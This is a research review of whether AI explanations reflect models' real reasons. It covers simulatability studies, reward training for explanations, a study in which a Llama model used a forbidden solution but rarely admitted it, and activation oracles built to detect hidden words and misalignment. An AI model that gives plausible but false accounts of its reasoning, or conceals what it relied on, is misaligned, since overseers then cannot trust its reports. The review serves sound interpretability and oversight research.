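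The AI was right about 84% of the beer reviews. People who saw its recommendation and its stated confidence got 89% right, and people who also saw an explanation got 88%. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead made people 5 points more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes unaided.

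The explanations for the law questions could not have been the AI's real reasons, because the researchers condensed them from a textbook and wrote a supporting argument for each wrong option themselves. Even so, 63% of participants who saw one version of these explanations rated the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. That version also gave the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made participants agree with the AI less often on those questions but did not make them more accurate overall.

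This experiment measured decisions rather than predictions, and explanations that make readers too trusting might still help them learn to predict an AI. But the experiment shows that people cannot be relied on to notice when an explanation has nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

### How much another model's explanation helps

Mayne and colleagues ran the largest recent test, on 18 models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted what that model would answer about a patient who differed in at most two recorded features. The explanations improved these predictions, with a normalised gain of 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of cases.

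The researchers then tested whether the gain came from self-knowledge. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. This second model had no access to the first model's reasons.

| Model family | Normalised gain from its own explanations | From another model's explanations | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
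| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

In every model family, models' explanations of their own answers helped prediction more than outside models' explanations did, and Mayne and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence of some self-knowledge. But an outside model's explanation achieved about nine tenths of the gain. Models that learned from similar text may have similar reasons, in which case an outside model often gives the real reason without having access to it. Or any sensible argument for the answer may help the predictor. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, so for most of the gain, it doesn't show whether the explanations give the model's real reasons.

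Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, a car would hit four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The models had no obvious incentive to hide their reasons in these tests, and Mayne and colleagues say it is unknown how the results would change if they had one.

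The predictors were language models, which may not respond to explanations as people do. In Hong and Roth's study, the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that such predictors can do well while barely using the explanations. They asked language models to predict the outputs of classifiers that were wrong on half of the test inputs, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors that knew only the task and the names of the classes scored over 70%, which means they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

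Very different explanations could also earn the same score. For a classifier of people's professions, one method associated dentists with words like "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another showed words like "Professor" and "Ph.D." as evidence against being a dentist. On the group of professions that included dentists, predictors averaged 71.2% with either method.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" stops predictors from relying on what they already know. But Poché and colleagues found that predictors then scored best with an explanation that only revealed that Class 0 meant "surgeon". They recommend including this kind of uninformative explanation in every such test, along with more cases where the classifier is wrong.

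Mayne and colleagues subtract how well predictors do without an explanation, which removes the effect of lucky guesses and shared mistakes. But an explanation can still improve predictions by reminding the predictor of medical facts that any good model would use, which may be why the outsiders did so well.

### Training models to explain themselves

Hase and colleagues trained small language models directly on simulatability. A second model, the simulator, tried to predict the first model's output. In one version, the explanation earned

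reward = α × *P*(output | question and explanation) − (1 − α) × *P*(output | explanation alone)

where *P* is the probability the simulator gives to the actual output and α sets the balance between the two terms. The second term penalises leaking. This version trained unstably. A version with the same aims but a different training method significantly improved one of four adjusted gains, from −15.8 to −10.1 points, so even those explanations still misled the simulator on average.

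In this game, the ground truth is the model's own output, which is easy to obtain. But the explainer can succeed by guessing the output from the input, because any text that leads the simulator to that output earns the reward, whether or not the text describes what produced it.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested more directly whether explanations give a model's real reasons. They gave a small Llama model algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. They then replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem and ran the model again. Accuracy fell by 18.1 points, so the model had evidently been using the solution. But it rarely said so, and the share of explanations in which it admitted using the book changed by only 1.6 points.

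Ordinary reward models made this worse, because they scored correct answers highly but penalised explanations that admitted to breaking the instruction. In another task, the model was told to avoid stereotypes when choosing a pronoun for someone with a stated job. When a reward model picked the best of 16 responses, stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. Ferreira and colleagues also trained models on the reward models' preferences. In seven of eight comparisons, the effect of the forbidden information grew, and admissions did not rise as much.

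Their remedy is to show the reward model what happened when they removed the forbidden information, so that it can recognise a false explanation. In these controlled tasks, models trained this way gave misleading explanations less often. Checking explanations against an experiment makes it much harder for a model to earn reward with a plausible story. A model without self-knowledge could still do well by admitting to using the book whenever it saw one, so the reward also has to penalise false admissions. Developers also have to know what to remove, and would catch the planner that relies on the gauge only if they thought to change the gauge.

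In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what parts of a network represent, how its internal activations affect one another, and which words in the input influence its output. They used the results of existing interpretability tools as the ground truth. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of these kinds.

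A model could guess some of the answers from the input, since the word "not" usually changes a sentence's meaning. But a more capable model should be at least as good at guessing. Li and colleagues found that training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the different model was much more capable. This suggests that the explainers used some information about their own workings, but they could still learn any mistakes the interpretability tools made, much as a reporter learns the mistakes of the people who label its examples.

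### Reading another model's activations

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Unlike a probe, which is built to answer one question, an activation oracle accepts any question. The oracle is a copy of the model that produced the activations, with some extra training. Researchers insert the activations at reserved places in the oracle's prompt, one for each word or part of a word that the original model processed.

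In part of its training, the oracle receives activations from a passage of ordinary web text and has to predict the words before or after it, so the text provides the ground truth. Researchers tested the oracle on models they had trained themselves, so they knew the correct answers. They trained one model to give hints about a secret word without stating it, and the oracle had to name the word. In another test, the oracle had to detect that extra training had made a model misaligned.

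*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the text behind the activations and answering from that. Such an oracle behaves much like the human simulator, which takes from the predictor only what a person could also see. This strategy could work for the secret word, because hints are meant to let a reader guess it, but it seems less likely to reveal misalignment if the text is harmless. A useful check would be to give the same text to an ordinary language model and count only the questions on which the oracle does better.

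According to the same paper, current oracles also invent details and give vague answers, and it is hard to verify whether an answer reflects the activations. The paper proposes better training conversations and activations from several layers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that a concept can be present in the activations even though the oracle cannot put it into words, and that extra training can cause this failure for particular concepts. So if an oracle doesn't mention the farmland, the council can't conclude that the predictor has no information about it.

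### From a system's behaviour to a plan's consequences

Most of this evidence is about explaining what a system does. A council also wants to know what will happen to the river. The council might learn that the planner recommends a levee for every town on a bend, and so predict its recommendations perfectly, without learning that levees can flood farms. It could also know exactly what the levee will do without knowing why the planner preferred it to a wetland.

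The two kinds of explanation differ less when the output is a forecast. Developers could ask the council what the system would forecast for the farmland if the levee were a metre lower, then run the predictor to score the council's guess. If the council did well on many versions of the plan, its beliefs about the consequences would closely match the system's forecast *q*. But someone would still have to ask about the farmland, and the predictor would have to forecast the state of the fields as well as the gauge readings.

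Plans are also free text, which nobody could predict word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) lets the reader infer a range of possible outputs and counts the prediction as correct if the actual output falls within it. Because a vague explanation would rule out almost no outputs, the method counts only cases where the reader can narrow the range considerably.

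The findings about readers probably apply to plans too. An explanation that makes people more confident about a model's answers without making their judgments more accurate could do the same for a forecast about a levee. The evidence that models have self-knowledge is less relevant. A model's knowledge of its own habits helps explain its answers, but the risk to the farmland depends on how rivers behave, and another model with the same data might explain that just as well. An activation oracle could directly help explain a plan's consequences, if it reads what the predictor represents about the fields and doesn't just reconstruct the input.

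### Two planners with the same record

Researchers could test this with two planners whose reasons they know. They would train one to recommend a levee when the fields will stay dry, and the other to recommend one when the gauge will read low. In 1,000 ordinary towns, the gauge works and both planners make the same recommendations. In another 100, silt blocks the gauge and the fields flood, so only the second planner recommends a levee. The researchers would use other towns with blocked gauges to teach the planners their rules, but would keep all towns with blocked gauges out of the explanation training.

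Each planner would then learn to explain itself, with a reward based on how well people predict its recommendations in the ordinary towns. An outsider who sees only those recommendations cannot tell the planners apart. If each planner's explanation still names its own rule, training for prediction has produced the real reasons even though the reward did not require them. If both explanations say that the fields decide the recommendation, at least one planner has met the objective without giving its real reason.

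People who had read the explanations would then predict the recommendations for the 100 towns, knowing which gauges were blocked with silt. Readers who believed the convenient story would be wrong about the second planner nearly every time. For comparison, a second group would read explanations by an outside model, and a third would read none.

If the planner gave the convenient story, researchers could add towns with blocked gauges to the explanation training until its explanation changed. In the earlier example, readers misapplied the true rule in five towns out of 100, so the true rule would give them better predictions than the convenient story once silt blocked more than five of the gauges. The planner's explanation would still leave out a reason that affects its decisions less often than readers misapply it.
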